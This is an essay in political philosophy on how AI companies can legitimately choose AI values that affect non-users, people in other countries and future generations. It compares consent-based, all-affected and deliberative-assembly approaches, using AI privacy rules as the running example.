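# Non-users, foreigners and future people under actual and hypothetical standards of acceptance for AI values

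## Two standards of acceptance and three groups who are rarely asked

An AI value choice is a decision about how an AI system behaves where people disagree about what is right. It may be a default that users can switch off, a rule for refusing certain requests, or a written principle that a company uses in training. Companies make most of these choices, and the effects reach beyond their customers to people who never use the product, people in other countries and people who do not exist yet. Such a choice is legitimate if the company has the right to make it for others. Philosophers test this in two main ways. One is to ask whether people have in fact accepted the choice. The other is to ask whether they would accept it, or could not reasonably reject it, even if nobody ever asks them.

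### What companies decide

Privacy is a clear example. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the models behind ChatGPT should behave, the assistant must decline requests for private or sensitive information about people, even when the information is somewhere online. In one example, a user who wants to propose a partnership to the employees of a firm called Acme asks for everybody's email, home address, phone number, social security number and credit card details. The assistant should withhold the private details and suggest another way of getting in touch. OpenAI counts both a flat refusal and scraping the web for the data as mistakes. In another example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The assistant should comply because the user already has the file and reformatting it adds little risk. Neither the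 alumni nor the Acme employees take part in these conversations, and some of them might well draw the line elsewhere.

The privacy rule is a hard rule, which means that neither users nor the developers who build on OpenAI's models can override it. A default, such as the assistant's tone, changes when a user asks for something else. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes who writes these rules and defaults. Anyone on the staff can comment or propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. Outsiders contribute through feedback forms, published criticism and some efforts to gather democratic input. OpenAI also concedes that a smarter model would not solve the problem, because models often work in areas with "no one morally correct answer" on which everyone can agree.

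Its main response is to leave many decisions to users and developers, so that the company does not decide moral questions for everybody. That works well enough for tone or format, but it would do little for the Acme employees, because the user making the decision is the person who wants their addresses.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that if it is coercive for an assistant to refuse to help someone buy meat or to draft an email in gendered language, the person or organisation that set the constraints is the one coercing, and the AI is only the means. They contrast two ways of settling what the constraints should be: deferring to moral theories and experts, or letting the affected people decide. Showing beyond doubt that a constraint was correct would justify it, but nobody can do this for contested questions. This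 leaves what they call a justificatory gap, which supporters of democratic methods hope to fill by giving the people affected a say. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that this succeeds without help from experts and from competition between differently aligned systems.

### The right to decide and belief in that right

If a survey found that most people trust AI companies to write these rules, the finding would bear directly on legitimacy in only one sense. In the descriptive, or sociological, sense used by the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when the people under it have faith in it, whether because of long tradition, a leader's personal appeal or trust in legal procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes this from the normative sense, in which legitimacy depends on whether power meets some benchmark of justification, and people's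 faith in it does not settle that. A company could therefore raise its sociological legitimacy with a good advertising campaign without strengthening its right to decide.

Not everyone draws such a sharp distinction. The political theorist David Beetham held that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's own beliefs. This requires more than people believing that the power is legitimate, but it still starts from what they think. The distinction is still worth keeping, because a test of actual acceptance also looks at real people's attitudes and is easily confused with legitimacy. Someone may think that OpenAI has every right to set a privacy rule but dislike the rule, or welcome the rule but think that a parliament should have written it.

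Whether the rule is good is a separate question. John Rawls, the American philosopher who revived the idea of a social contract, allowed that institutions can be legitimate but unjust, because legitimacy is a weaker requirement than justice. Philip Pettit separates the two further, arguing that a state is illegitimate if it imposes even a just social order in the wrong way. By the same reasoning, an AI company might have the right to impose a poor privacy rule, or lack the right to impose an excellent one.

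### Acceptance given and acceptance imagined

Actual acceptance is agreement that a real person has given, as when a patient signs a consent form before surgery. Votes, survey answers and deliberations can also be forms of it. Hypothetical acceptability means that people would accept something, or could not reasonably reject it, under specified conditions, whether or not anyone asks them. A surgeon relies on it when operating on an unconscious patient on the grounds that the patient would agree if awake.

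Both ideas are old in political philosophy. John Locke held that no one comes under the political power of another without their own consent, though he counted tacit as well as express consent. The contemporary philosopher A. John Simmons also requires actual consent. He argues that a state may be morally better than no state and still lack authority over a particular person until that person agrees to it. Immanuel Kant treated the social contract as a test for laws, without claiming that it had ever taken place. A law passes if everyone could have consented to it.

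"Would accept" is ambiguous about who accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* distinguishes two readings. It can mean what people as they now are would answer if surveyed, which is at least partly an empirical matter. It can also mean what they would answer if they were better informed or more impartial, which is the reading most contract theorists prefer.

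The entry gives such theories a general form in which imagined choosers, *N*, settle on a rule in some specified setting, and real people, *N\**, will live under it. The choosers' decision gives the real people a reason to support and follow the rule only if the real people can share the considerations that moved the choosers. For a privacy rule, *N* might be a few well-informed people who do not know whether they will be the person searching or the person found. The more *N* differs from *N\**, the more the justification depends on whether those considerations can be shared.

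Ronald Dworkin objected that an agreement a wiser version of someone would have made cannot bind the actual person, who never made it. The usual reply is that it doesn't need to bind anyone, because imagined agreement is a way of finding out what reasons people have. This seems right as far as it goes, but if imagined agreement only reveals reasons, it creates no new obligation, and a follower of Simmons will ask where the company's authority is supposed to come from.

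The two tests can give different results. People sometimes agree to things they had good reason to refuse, for instance because somebody misled them, and sometimes refuse things to which there is no reasonable objection. In *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, Taebi (2016) thinks policymakers rely too heavily on social acceptance when they judge risky technology, and that they miss most when the risks cross borders or generations. Taebi's example is a nuclear waste repository shared by several countries. A town could vote to host one by a large majority, but the vote would leave out everybody who will live beside the site three hundred years later. Taebi wants ethical analysis and the study of public opinion done together, because ethical analysis alone usually lacks the views of the people concerned.

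### Non-users, foreigners and future people

An affected non-user is a living person who does not use an AI system but whose interests are affected by the choice of its values. The Acme employees are non-users in the story as OpenAI tells it. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, gives a case with higher stakes, the software that some police forces use to predict where crime will occur. The software learns from arrest records, which are a better measure of where the police have been than of where crime happens. So it directs officers back to neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, where they make more arrests that feed the next prediction. Residents do not use the program, and they have the least access to anyone who could correct it.

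LaCroix sorts the people around an AI system into "shareholders", who build, deploy, regulate, profit from or use it, and "stakeholders", whom it affects directly or indirectly. "Shareholder" is an odd word for a customer, but the grouping makes some sense, because a customer can complain, change the settings or leave. Steingrüber and Baum emphasise the option to leave. They argue that a user whose assistant refuses to buy meat is not coerced if the user could just as well use another assistant or walk to the shop. An Acme employee cannot escape a profile by switching assistants, because the employee was never using one.

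Foreigners here are people who live outside the country where the company makes its choice. LaCroix points out that a small number of organisations can influence millions of people across jurisdictions and cultures. Most of those people have no vote in the country whose law governs the company. The same rule can also have different effects in different countries. An address that anyone may look up in one country could help the police find a dissident in another. OpenAI accepts that whether information is private depends partly on context, but someone still has to decide which context the assistant assumes.

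Future people are those not yet born when the company decides. Some effects on them are concrete, since records last and a parent's profile can follow a child. Others come from the system's own values. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, warn against aligning a system with a fixed objective, because values shift with social and environmental conditions. They give the example of growing concern for sustainability, which might call for a system to rank that value above others it now puts first. A company that sets a priority today may be setting it for people who would rank things differently, in ways the company cannot know.

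The dispute depends largely on why each group is missing. The company could ask non-users and foreigners, but it usually doesn't. Asking them would take money and translators, and finding them is a serious obstacle. Martin and Schinzinger proposed *informed consent*, the medical principle that a person should understand a risk and agree to it beforehand, as a model for new technology. But *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* points out that it may be very hard to identify everyone a new technology might affect, let alone ask them all. With a larger budget, the company could still reach more of them, and a random sample would give some idea of what the rest think.

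A company cannot survey future people, however much it spends, because they have no opinions yet. By the time they do, the company will have long since chosen its AI's values. A missing answer from a foreigner alive today may show that the company did not try to get one, but a missing answer from a future person shows nothing about the company. Anyone who proposes a standard that requires an answer from everyone therefore has to explain what to do when an answer is impossible.

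One person can belong to two groups. Someone in Nairobi who has never used an American company's assistant is both a foreigner and a non-user, while a neighbour who uses it every day is only a foreigner. Once future people are alive, they too will be users or non-users, at home or abroad.

### Ten people and a profile

An invented case makes the standards easier to compare. A company is considering a rule that would let its assistant compile profiles of named private people from whatever information is available. This is close to the request about Acme that OpenAI tells its models to turn down in part. The rule would affect ten people. Six are users, who might be checking up on a prospective tenant or tracing an old classmate, and each gains 5. The other four are outsiders, and each loses 6. Two are non-users in the company's own country, one is a non-user abroad, and one is not yet born.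 The unborn person might lose out because an insurer, thirty years on, finds a hereditary illness listed in a profile of the mother. The child will be born whether or not the company adopts the rule.

| People | Number | Change for each under the rule | Could the company ask them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 | +5 | Yes, through the product |
| Non-users at home | 2 | −6 | Yes, if it finds them |
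| Non-user abroad | 1 | −6 | Yes, if it finds them |
| Person not yet born | 1 | −6 | No |

Without the rule, everyone stays at 0. With it, the gains total 30 and the losses total 24, and the positions differ partly on whether the net gain of 6 should count for anything.

The figures depend on the substantial assumption that gains and losses to different people can be measured on one scale, so that a loss of 6 to the person abroad is larger than a gain of 5 to a user. Some bargaining models described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoid comparing one person's utility with another's, and in practice nobody could put a number on the harm from a leaked address with much confidence. The example stipulates the numbers so that any disagreement about the rule comes from the standards and not from the facts.

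Four positions differ on what the company needs before it can rightfully adopt the rule. Consent theorists who follow Locke hold that only people's actual acceptance can give anyone the authority to decide for them. Defenders of the all-affected principle hold that everyone whose interests the rule affects should have a say in it, so they must work out who counts as affected. Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the rule, and they ask this on behalf of all ten people, whether or not the company has spoken to them. Advocates of trustees would have the company ask the people it can reach, and would appoint someone to speak or vote for the person not yet born.

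## The view that only acceptance actually given can confer authority

Consent theorists would tell the company to ask people. Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), the classic statement of their view, starts from the premise that people are by nature free, equal and independent. Any number of them may agree to form a community with a government, because their agreement leaves everyone else as free as before. Within the community the majority decides, but only because each member agreed to that on joining.

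Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, sets out what consent must be to confer authority. To consent is to give someone else a special right to act where normally only you are free to act, and to take on a duty not to interfere. You must consent knowingly, voluntarily and on purpose, but you can do so insincerely, just as you can make a promise you mean to break.

Liking a rule is therefore not enough to give it authority. Simmons distinguishes consent as an attitude of approval from consent as an act, and only the act changes anyone's rights. If nine in ten strangers told a pollster that they would be happy for an assistant to profile them, the company would learn about their attitudes but would still have no right to profile any of them. Strict consent theorists would not count those answers as acceptance.

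### Why nobody else can supply it

Much of the value of consent lies in being able to refuse it. Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, rejects consent theory but gives a good example in its favour. If someone asks to touch you, they normally may not do so until you agree, even if it would be wrong to refuse.

On this view, one adult can consent for another only with that person's authorisation. Simmons uses this point against the old idea that a nation's founders bound their descendants by an original contract, since the descendants could not have authorised anyone to consent for them. Consent theorists would not have people bound at birth even to a perfect state, because they would rather leave people free to reject a good government than let someone else decide what is good for them.

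Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, compares the state to a business. An insurance company may be efficient, charitable and cheap, and its existence may be a good thing, but none of this gives it the right to enrol you and bill you. The comparison applies equally to an AI company. An excellent privacy rule gives people a reason to accept it, but they are still free to refuse it.

Locke's premise of natural freedom supports the view less than it seems to. Estlund points out that if "naturally free" means that no adult is under another's authority without accepting it, the premise only restates the conclusion. The remaining support comes from cases like the unwanted touch and the unwanted insurer. These are persuasive, but both involve something that plainly belongs to the person refusing, a body or a bank account. A profile assembled from scattered public facts less obviously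 belongs to its subject in the same way.

Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require action, but the profile rule does not require the outsiders to do anything. To apply their theory here, consent theorists have to argue that the company is taking something that was the outsider's to grant. That is plausible for a home address or a medical history. It is much less plausible for the tone in which an assistant discusses tax policy, where a consent theorist could well say that outsiders have nothing to consent to.

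### What the company owes people who never agreed

Consent theorists conclude that the company lacks authority over anyone who has not agreed, but not that the person's interests count for nothing. On the stricter of the two Lockean positions that Simmons describes, everyone has a duty not to harm others directly and to do their share for the helpless, whether they belong to a legitimate state, an illegitimate one or none. They have these duties even if they never agreed to them. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, notes that few moral theorists would make the duty not to harm people depend on having agreed to it.

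Each of the four outsiders in the example can complain both that the company never got their permission and that the rule leaves them worse off by 6. The complaint about harm doesn't depend on consent theory being true. They could still complain about the lack of permission if the rule did them good because, as Simmons observes, doing someone an unsolicited favour does not normally give you the right to direct them.

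### Three ways to read silence

The four outsiders have said nothing so far. The company could treat their silence as acceptance, as refusal, or as no answer.

Locke was generous with the yes. He thought that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its roads gives *tacit consent* to its laws for as long as the enjoyment lasts. This is supposed to be actual consent, given without words. Simmons agrees that such a thing exists. A chairman tells the board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, asks for objections and hears none. The members have consented, because their silence met five conditions:

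- They knew that someone was asking for their consent.
- They had a reasonable period in which to object, and knew how to do it.
- They knew when that period ended.
- Objecting was reasonably easy.
- Objecting would not have cost them dearly.

If the chairman in Simmons's example had asked objectors to signal by cutting off an arm, their silence would not have shown consent. Locke's traveller, who supposedly consents to a government by using its roads, doesn't consent either, because no one has asked him whether he does. Simmons thinks using the road may create an obligation of fairness or gratitude, but that Locke was wrong to call it consent.

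Suppose the company posts its profile rule online and allows a month for comments. The two non-users at home never see the page. The company could fix this by sending them a letter with a deadline and a prepaid reply. The non-user abroad would need a letter in the right language, and perhaps a safe way to answer if objecting would draw attention to an address the local police want. No letter can reach the person not yet born. If the company counts that person's silence as consent anyway, it can do whatever it likes, because the person would be equally silent about a loss of 6, a loss of 60 or a ban on profiles.

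Tacit consent still has defenders. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defines it as the absence of active dissent, and Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, treats it as a reasonable but rebuttable presumption of actual consent. Both have in mind people living under a government, who can at least protest. A rebuttable presumption might be fair to the neighbours once they have received their letters, but the unborn person could not rebut it until long after the company had acted on it.

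Treating silence as refusal has some merit for living people. Agmon (2016), in *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?*, argues that if we don't know whether someone has consented, we must find out before governing them. A company that had to treat the two neighbours and the person abroad as refusing would have every reason to look for them. But the unborn person would count as refusing for as long as the company had to decide. That person has not agreed to a ban on profiles either, or to leaving the matter open, so the company would have no permissible course. Locke saw a milder version of the problem. He wrote that if a community needed every member's consent for each act, illness and business alone would keep enough people away to dissolve it on the day it was formed.

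The remaining option is to leave the silent out of the count, as elections usually do with people who stay at home. This excludes the neighbours because the company didn't look for them, the person abroad because it didn't translate, and the unborn person because there was nobody to ask. The six users then decide for all four. The company could find the neighbours if it tried, but it has an incentive not to, because they would probably vote against the rule.

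### Jefferson's nineteen years

Consent theorists faced the problem of future people long before AI. Locke said that a father's agreements cannot bind his children. Jefferson extended the point to whole generations in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it and live off it but may not burden it with debts for their successors to pay. He thought that, by the law of nature, generations relate to each other as independent nations do, so no society can make a perpetual constitution, or even a perpetual law.

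To find out how long a law could last, Jefferson took a table of deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon and imagined a society with steady births and deaths. Half of the people over 21 alive at any moment would be dead in eighteen years and eight months, which he rounded up to nineteen years. He concluded that a law lapses after nineteen years unless the living pass it again, because the majority that could have made it no longer exists. Enforcing it any longer, he wrote, is "an act of force, and not of right".

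One reply is that the living can repeal any law they dislike. Jefferson thought this a poor substitute because the people cannot all assemble, they are represented unequally and sometimes corruptly, and factions obstruct every proposal. Laws that stay in force until repealed therefore tend to survive even if nobody wants them.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 with several practical worries. A constitution revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, a missed deadline could leave the country without a government, and people would fight over property whenever the laws protecting it came up for renewal. Some debts, such as those incurred in repelling an invasion, also benefit the unborn, and it seems fair that later generations should help to pay them.

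Madison's best objection was that a majority can bind a minority only if everyone has first agreed to majority rule. People who come of age after the vote have agreed neither to the law nor to majority rule. Without some doctrine of tacit assent, Madison argued, society would have to pass every law again unanimously whenever new members arrived, or get each newcomer's express assent to majority rule.

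### The lost generation

Agmon develops the problem of the newcomers into a formal objection:

1. Generation X approves the laws by majority vote.
2. The laws stay in force for nineteen years, until generation Z takes part in the next vote.
3. Everyone who reaches voting age in between, generation Y, has to wait up to nineteen years for a say.
4. During that time the dead do not govern generation Y, but generation X does, and generation Y has not consented to that.

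In Jefferson's model, the number of adults stays constant, and half of those who could vote at the start of the term are dead by its end. People who have come of age since the vote must have replaced them, so on the last day of the term about 174,000 people, half the adult population, are living under laws on which they never voted.

More frequent votes would shorten the wait, but even with a vote every four years, some people would live for up to four years under laws they had no chance to approve. Agmon thinks more frequent votes would also have greater drawbacks. Victor Muñiz-Fraticelli has argued that even a nineteen-year cycle would bring instability and make long projects impossible. The philosopher Michael Otsuka thinks this is too pessimistic, because Britain and Israel can change their basic laws by a simple majority but seldom make major reforms.

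Bertram (2004), in *If the past is another country, how about a declaration of independence?*, reports that Otsuka accepts that Jefferson's plan misses people who have just come of age. Otsuka's own solution is to repair tacit consent by making leaving a real option. David Hume had mocked the idea that a poor peasant consents to a government by staying put. One might as well say, Hume argued, that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain because he doesn't jump into the sea. Otsuka responds that wealth must be distributed equally enough that everyone can move, there must be many different political societies to choose from, and a body above them must settle their borders and disputes. Under those conditions, staying would amount to consent.

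Agmon replies that this does not solve the original difficulty. If Otsuka's conditions held, everyone who stayed would consent by staying, including generation Y, and Jefferson's votes would be unnecessary. The conditions do not hold, so we can't infer consent from the fact that generation Y stays. Simmons gives a reason to doubt that staying would amount to consent even if they did hold. Most people value home, family and friends above all, and they can't take these with them when they leave, however much money they have.

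Bertram wonders whether all this is a *reductio* of the view that legitimacy must be voluntary, that is, whether the view has consequences so absurd that we should reject it. The political theorist Jacob Levy, commenting on Bertram's post, thought we must give up either consent theory or the idea that any state could be legitimate, and leaned towards giving up consent theory. Simmons accepts that consent binds very few citizens of modern states.

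### Expiry dates for AI values

A company could follow Jefferson more easily than a state could. Property titles don't depend on the profile rule, so the company could put the rule to a new vote every year, and newcomers would wait at most a year to vote on it. Jefferson's argument about repeal also applies. At present, an outsider who dislikes a rule must persuade the company to change it, perhaps through a feedback form. If the rule expired, the company would have to win support for keeping it.

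But an assistant still receives requests after a rule lapses. If the rule banned profiles, its expiry would in effect permit them. The company would need a fallback, which would be another value choice that needs somebody's consent.

The profiles also outlast the rule. In the example, the insurer finds the mother's illness thirty years later, and the company might have dropped the rule decades before that. Jefferson's limit on debt is more useful here than his limit on laws. He wanted France to declare that it could not validly contract more debt than it could repay within nineteen years. A company could likewise adopt only rules whose effects it can undo before the next vote. It would then have to delete all the profiles when the rule expired, which may be impossible once insurers have copies.

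Regular votes do little to give an AI company authority over people abroad. Agmon, drawing on Otsuka's account of Jefferson's quarrel with Madison, imagines a foreign country declaring that its laws apply in the United States and letting Americans repeal them by majority vote. Americans would still say that the laws had no authority over them. People in other countries could say the same to an AI company that invited them to vote on its rules every year. They might welcome the invitation, and it would probably lead to better rules, but they never agreed to let the company settle the matter by a vote.

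### Six votes to none

Now suppose the company consults only its six users about the profile rule. Each gains 5, so all of them vote in favour. If silence counts as neither a yes nor a no, the rule has passed unanimously. It may then seem that consent theorists must accept the result, since everyone who answered said yes.

A careful defender of this view would not take the 6–0 vote to settle whether the company may profile the outsiders. Simmons holds that a state is legitimate or illegitimate towards each person separately. By the same reasoning, the six votes can give the company rights only against the six people who cast them. The company gains nothing from the outsiders' silence, so it has no more right to profile them than it had before the consultation. The result seems decisive only if one overlooks that the company also needs authority over the people who gave no answer.

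The users also voted on something that was not theirs to give. A person who consents gives up a freedom of their own, and no user has a right over a stranger's address that they could give the company. Locke let people make agreements among themselves because those agreements did not affect the freedom of outsiders, but this one makes each outsider worse off by 6.

Inviting all ten would not have been enough either, even if the unborn person could somehow have attended. The vote would presumably have gone 6–4, and it would bind the four only if they had agreed beforehand to accept the outcome. Attending would not show that they had agreed to this. Agmon gives the case of Mohanad, a Palestinian who became an Israeli citizen after Jewish forces took his city in 1948. He votes to improve the chances of electing someone who will look after his interests, and it would be wrong to infer that he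 consents to the state's authority. An outsider might likewise join the company's consultation to stop a bad rule.

For a state, this strictness points towards anarchy, since no government has everyone's consent. The company can choose not to adopt the rule, which leaves all ten people at 0, or it can offer a narrower register of users who agree to let one another look them up. Some value choices can't be avoided this way. An assistant asked about abortion has to answer in some way or decline, and people who never agreed to either may have a stake in which it does.

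Even the register raises a problem if one of the six users is the unborn person's mother and she agrees to a profile that mentions her hereditary illness. The fact is hers to disclose, but it will also be a fact about her child. Locke's principle that parents cannot bind their children counts against relying on her agreement. Yet if the child's missing consent were enough to stop her, nobody with a hereditary illness could tell anyone about it. The duty not to harm others gives the child some protection, but consent theory does not determine how far that protection may limit the mother's freedom.

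## Giving everyone affected a say

Most democrats would find consent theory too strict. They agree that six users cannot accept a rule on behalf of ten, but they think a group may decide by majority as long as everyone with something at stake can take part. They would object to the 6–0 vote because four people were missing, and would invite those four to vote.

This is something the company could actually do, but it also loosens what counts as acceptance. Someone who votes against the profile rule and loses has not consented to it in Simmons's sense, and may still hate it. Defenders of this view hold that a chance to take part on fair terms is enough to give the company the right to act on the result.

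### A vote on who may vote

The company first has to decide whom to invite. It could hold a vote on that, but that vote would need a list of voters too. If it asks only the six users, they may well say that only customers should count. If it asks all ten people, the six users can still outvote the other four and exclude them, and it would be odd to call that a democratic reason for leaving them out.

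The British lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956 that "the people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people." The American political scientist Frederick Whelan named this difficulty the *boundary problem* in 1983. He observed that democracy always refers to a particular community governing itself, and that democratic theory gives no clear guidance on how to set that community's boundaries. Most states got their borders from wars, dynasties and accidents, and held elections inside them afterwards. When a province wants to secede, someone has to decide whether the province or the whole country votes before a referendum can settle the matter.

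An AI company also has a ready-made boundary in its list of account holders, but it keeps that list so that people can log in and pay, not to decide who should have a say. To draw a better boundary, the company needs a principle that does not itself depend on a vote.

### What touches all

The best-known candidate is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, that what touches all similarly must be approved by all. Taken literally, the maxim gives each person concerned a veto, but modern democrats usually ask for less. The American political theorist Robert Dahl held that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government, which still allows them to be outvoted.

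Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also listed reasons to worry about it. Three residents of one city may have different stakes in its schools and zoning, so perhaps each should vote on some questions and not on others. People who pay more tax might claim more votes. And a Latin American friend had told Dahl, half seriously, that people in his country should have a vote in American elections because the results affected their country.

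Fung and Gray suspect that some of these supposed absurdities are now advantages. They borrow a case from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere from a base in Texas. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms. Under the all-affected principle, everyone in the world should have a say, even if Texans are content. An AI company with customers in most countries is in a similar position, since its home government may be content with a rule that harms people in other countries.

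The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle implies nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything, at least through representatives. Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, and that depends on who takes part, so we can't use the outcome to choose the voters. If the company adopts the profile rule, it affects people whose details are online. If it decides instead to sell its records to insurers, it affects a different set of people. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which is nearly everyone because a decision could in principle have almost any outcome.

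Goodin concedes that this is hopelessly impractical. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, says it would require a world government at best, and at worst a global electorate ruling on every side effect of everything. Each person's share in such a decision would also be tiny. Giving everyone a say seems absurd for a local zoning dispute, but less so for a rule in an assistant that people use in nearly every country, because that rule might affect almost anyone. Non-users and foreigners would also get a say without first having to prove that the company had harmed them.

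### The narrower alternative

Many theorists prefer the *all-subjected principle*, under which only people bound or coerced by a decision have a claim to take part in it. Fung and Gray connect it with Locke and Rousseau, who asked what could justify a government in commanding its subjects. The principle keeps electorates to a manageable size and explains why citizens have a vote and tourists do not.

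Warren objects that its defenders treat democratising states as the main task, although even capable states no longer control everything that matters to their citizens. Warren also objects that they justify democracy only as protection against illegitimate command, and leave out what people can achieve by governing themselves together.

The principle fits an AI company badly because the company's rules restrict nobody except, at most, its users. Read strictly, it would give a say only to the six users, who all gain from the profile rule, and exclude the four outsiders, who all lose from it.

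Its defenders can reply that the outsiders should turn to their own governments, which do bind them and could outlaw profiling. That is a fair answer for the two non-users at home, but the non-user abroad may live under a government with no power over the company. The case of the person not yet born also raises the question of whether one generation can subject another to anything.

### Bigger shares, smaller voices

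If Goodin is right about what the all-affected principle implies, its defenders need a version people could use. The most obvious change is to give a larger say to those with more at stake. Fung and Gray find this a more natural reading of the principle than equal votes for everyone above some threshold, and point out that we already do so roughly. For example, a school's parent–teacher association admits parents and teachers but not the rest of the neighbourhood.

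Warren would count only effects on two essential interests: *self-development* (building the abilities a person needs to realise their potential) and *self-determination* (governing one's life, alone and with others). Security, shelter and education weigh heavily, while failing to get a seat at a new film weighs almost nothing. Warren expects separate, overlapping bodies for problems such as trade, migration or climate, and notes that UN agencies and treaty organisations already do some of this work. A body that dealt only with how AI systems handle personal information would fit this pattern.

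The objection to weighting votes by how much people stand to lose is that someone has to set the weights. Everyone involved has a reason to exaggerate their losses, and whoever sets the weights may in effect decide the result. The boundary problem of who gets a vote then returns as a problem of how much each vote counts.

Another change is to offer people influence without a vote. Warren lists public argument, protest, legal standing, advocacy groups and the freedom to leave. Fung and Gray add a passive kind, in which the law requires decision-makers to review how their choices affect other people. Most of Goodin's problem then disappears, because people whose interests are only slightly affected can be heard without getting a vote. But a company can read every comment on its profile rule and still adopt the rule unchanged. Fung and Gray also describe a modest use of the principle as a tripwire.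 When a decision badly affects people who have no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate. The four outsiders' situation would certainly call for an investigation, though it might conclude that they need enforceable rights more than a say in the decision.

In an account designed for global institutions, the political theorist Terry Macdonald would start from the bodies that actually exercise power across borders, including companies, charities and markets, and make them more inclusive. This helps with Goodin's circle, because researchers can study whom an existing company affects without predicting every decision it might make. Macdonald also counts conduct as participation, since people shape institutions when they comply, evade the rules, delay, or give and withhold money.

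Critics worry that starting from existing institutions will entrench those institutions' injustices. Macdonald replies that people can work through an institution and protest against it at the same time. The account faces a harder problem with AI, because the company never depended on non-users' cooperation, so they have none to withhold.

### Landemore's assembly of humanity

In 2026 several groups tried to turn the idea into institutions for AI. The most ambitious plan belongs to Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale. An early version appeared when Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, argued for selection by lot, the method courts use to find jurors. Landemore still thinks the ideal would be in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly. But there may not be time,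 so Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes building up to it in three steps:

1. AI companies use their own assistants to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months this yields a short draft that most people could endorse, with regional disagreements left visible.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, in real time, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct it.
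3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, send their conclusions to a global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, which can ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

The resulting document would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. Countries and companies that ignored it would risk their reputations and might lose access to joint safety research or chip supplies.

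The quick first step is the weakest for the people this report covers. OpenAI, Google and Meta each report roughly a billion monthly users for their assistants. Even if nobody used more than one, that would be about three billion of the world's more than eight billion people, and the companies would miss most of the rest. Landemore admits that a document based on such input would have limited legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women in the room, and that later generations corrected them. That is true, but the correction took a long time, and women lived under those constitutions in the meantime. In the example, insurers would have the profiles well before anyone reached the third step.

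Landemore also worries about the AI systems that would summarise the answers. *The Economist* compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey and found that many models' values were more extreme than those of the average respondent in the 88 countries surveyed. Some were more secular or individualist than any society. Such models could easily shift a foreigner's answer towards somebody else's values when summarising it.

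Efforts so far have been pilots. Landemore cites a 2022 exercise in which nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed harassment in Meta's virtual-reality platform, and one in which Anthropic interviewed nearly 81,000 people across 159 countries, all of them users of its assistant. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to test ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, thinks it fell far short of what the company's reach would allow. Gardels, in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*, cites Engaged California, a state-run online platform where residents deliberate about AI and work, as a working example of the second step.

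By September, Landemore (2026) had proposed another job for an assembly, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. Companies and governments might all prefer to slow down, but each needs to believe that its rivals are slowing down too. Evaluators hired by the companies can't provide that assurance. An assembly that represented humanity's diversity and was independent of both companies and governments might serve as a witness they could all believe. Independence also matters for the profile rule. *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* (demnext) reports that one speaker asked whether deliberation can count as real oversight when the organisation it is supposed to govern has commissioned it. The company in the example would choose the question, pay for the meeting and decide what to do with the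 answer.

### The Citizens' Track and the UN

The Citizens' Track is a campaign to attach public deliberation to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new series of international meetings. Its submission to the organisers, *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026), names affected non-users, including communities without internet access where AI is already changing schools, jobs, media and health care. Davies warns that online consultation alone will not reach these communities, so local organisations would have to seek them out.

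Anyone could join a community assembly. For the global level, Davies suggests following a recent climate assembly, which chose 100 people by lot and gave them more than 40 hours of learning before they made recommendations. The campaigners want *docking points*, which are fixed ways for such an assembly to contribute to the UN meetings, such as helping to set the agenda or speaking in the main sessions. They also want affected communities to help check whether governments keep their promises. The assembly would not be able to overrule a government or a company under these proposals.

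Influence of this kind sometimes works. In 2025 Britain's Department for Education commissioned classroom discussions about AI, which reached more than 1,000 students in six weeks. Many students wanted to protect their relationships with teachers, and Davies reports that the government changed its standards for AI in schools as a result. It helped that the department had the power to change those standards, whereas the UN Dialogue has no such power over an AI company.

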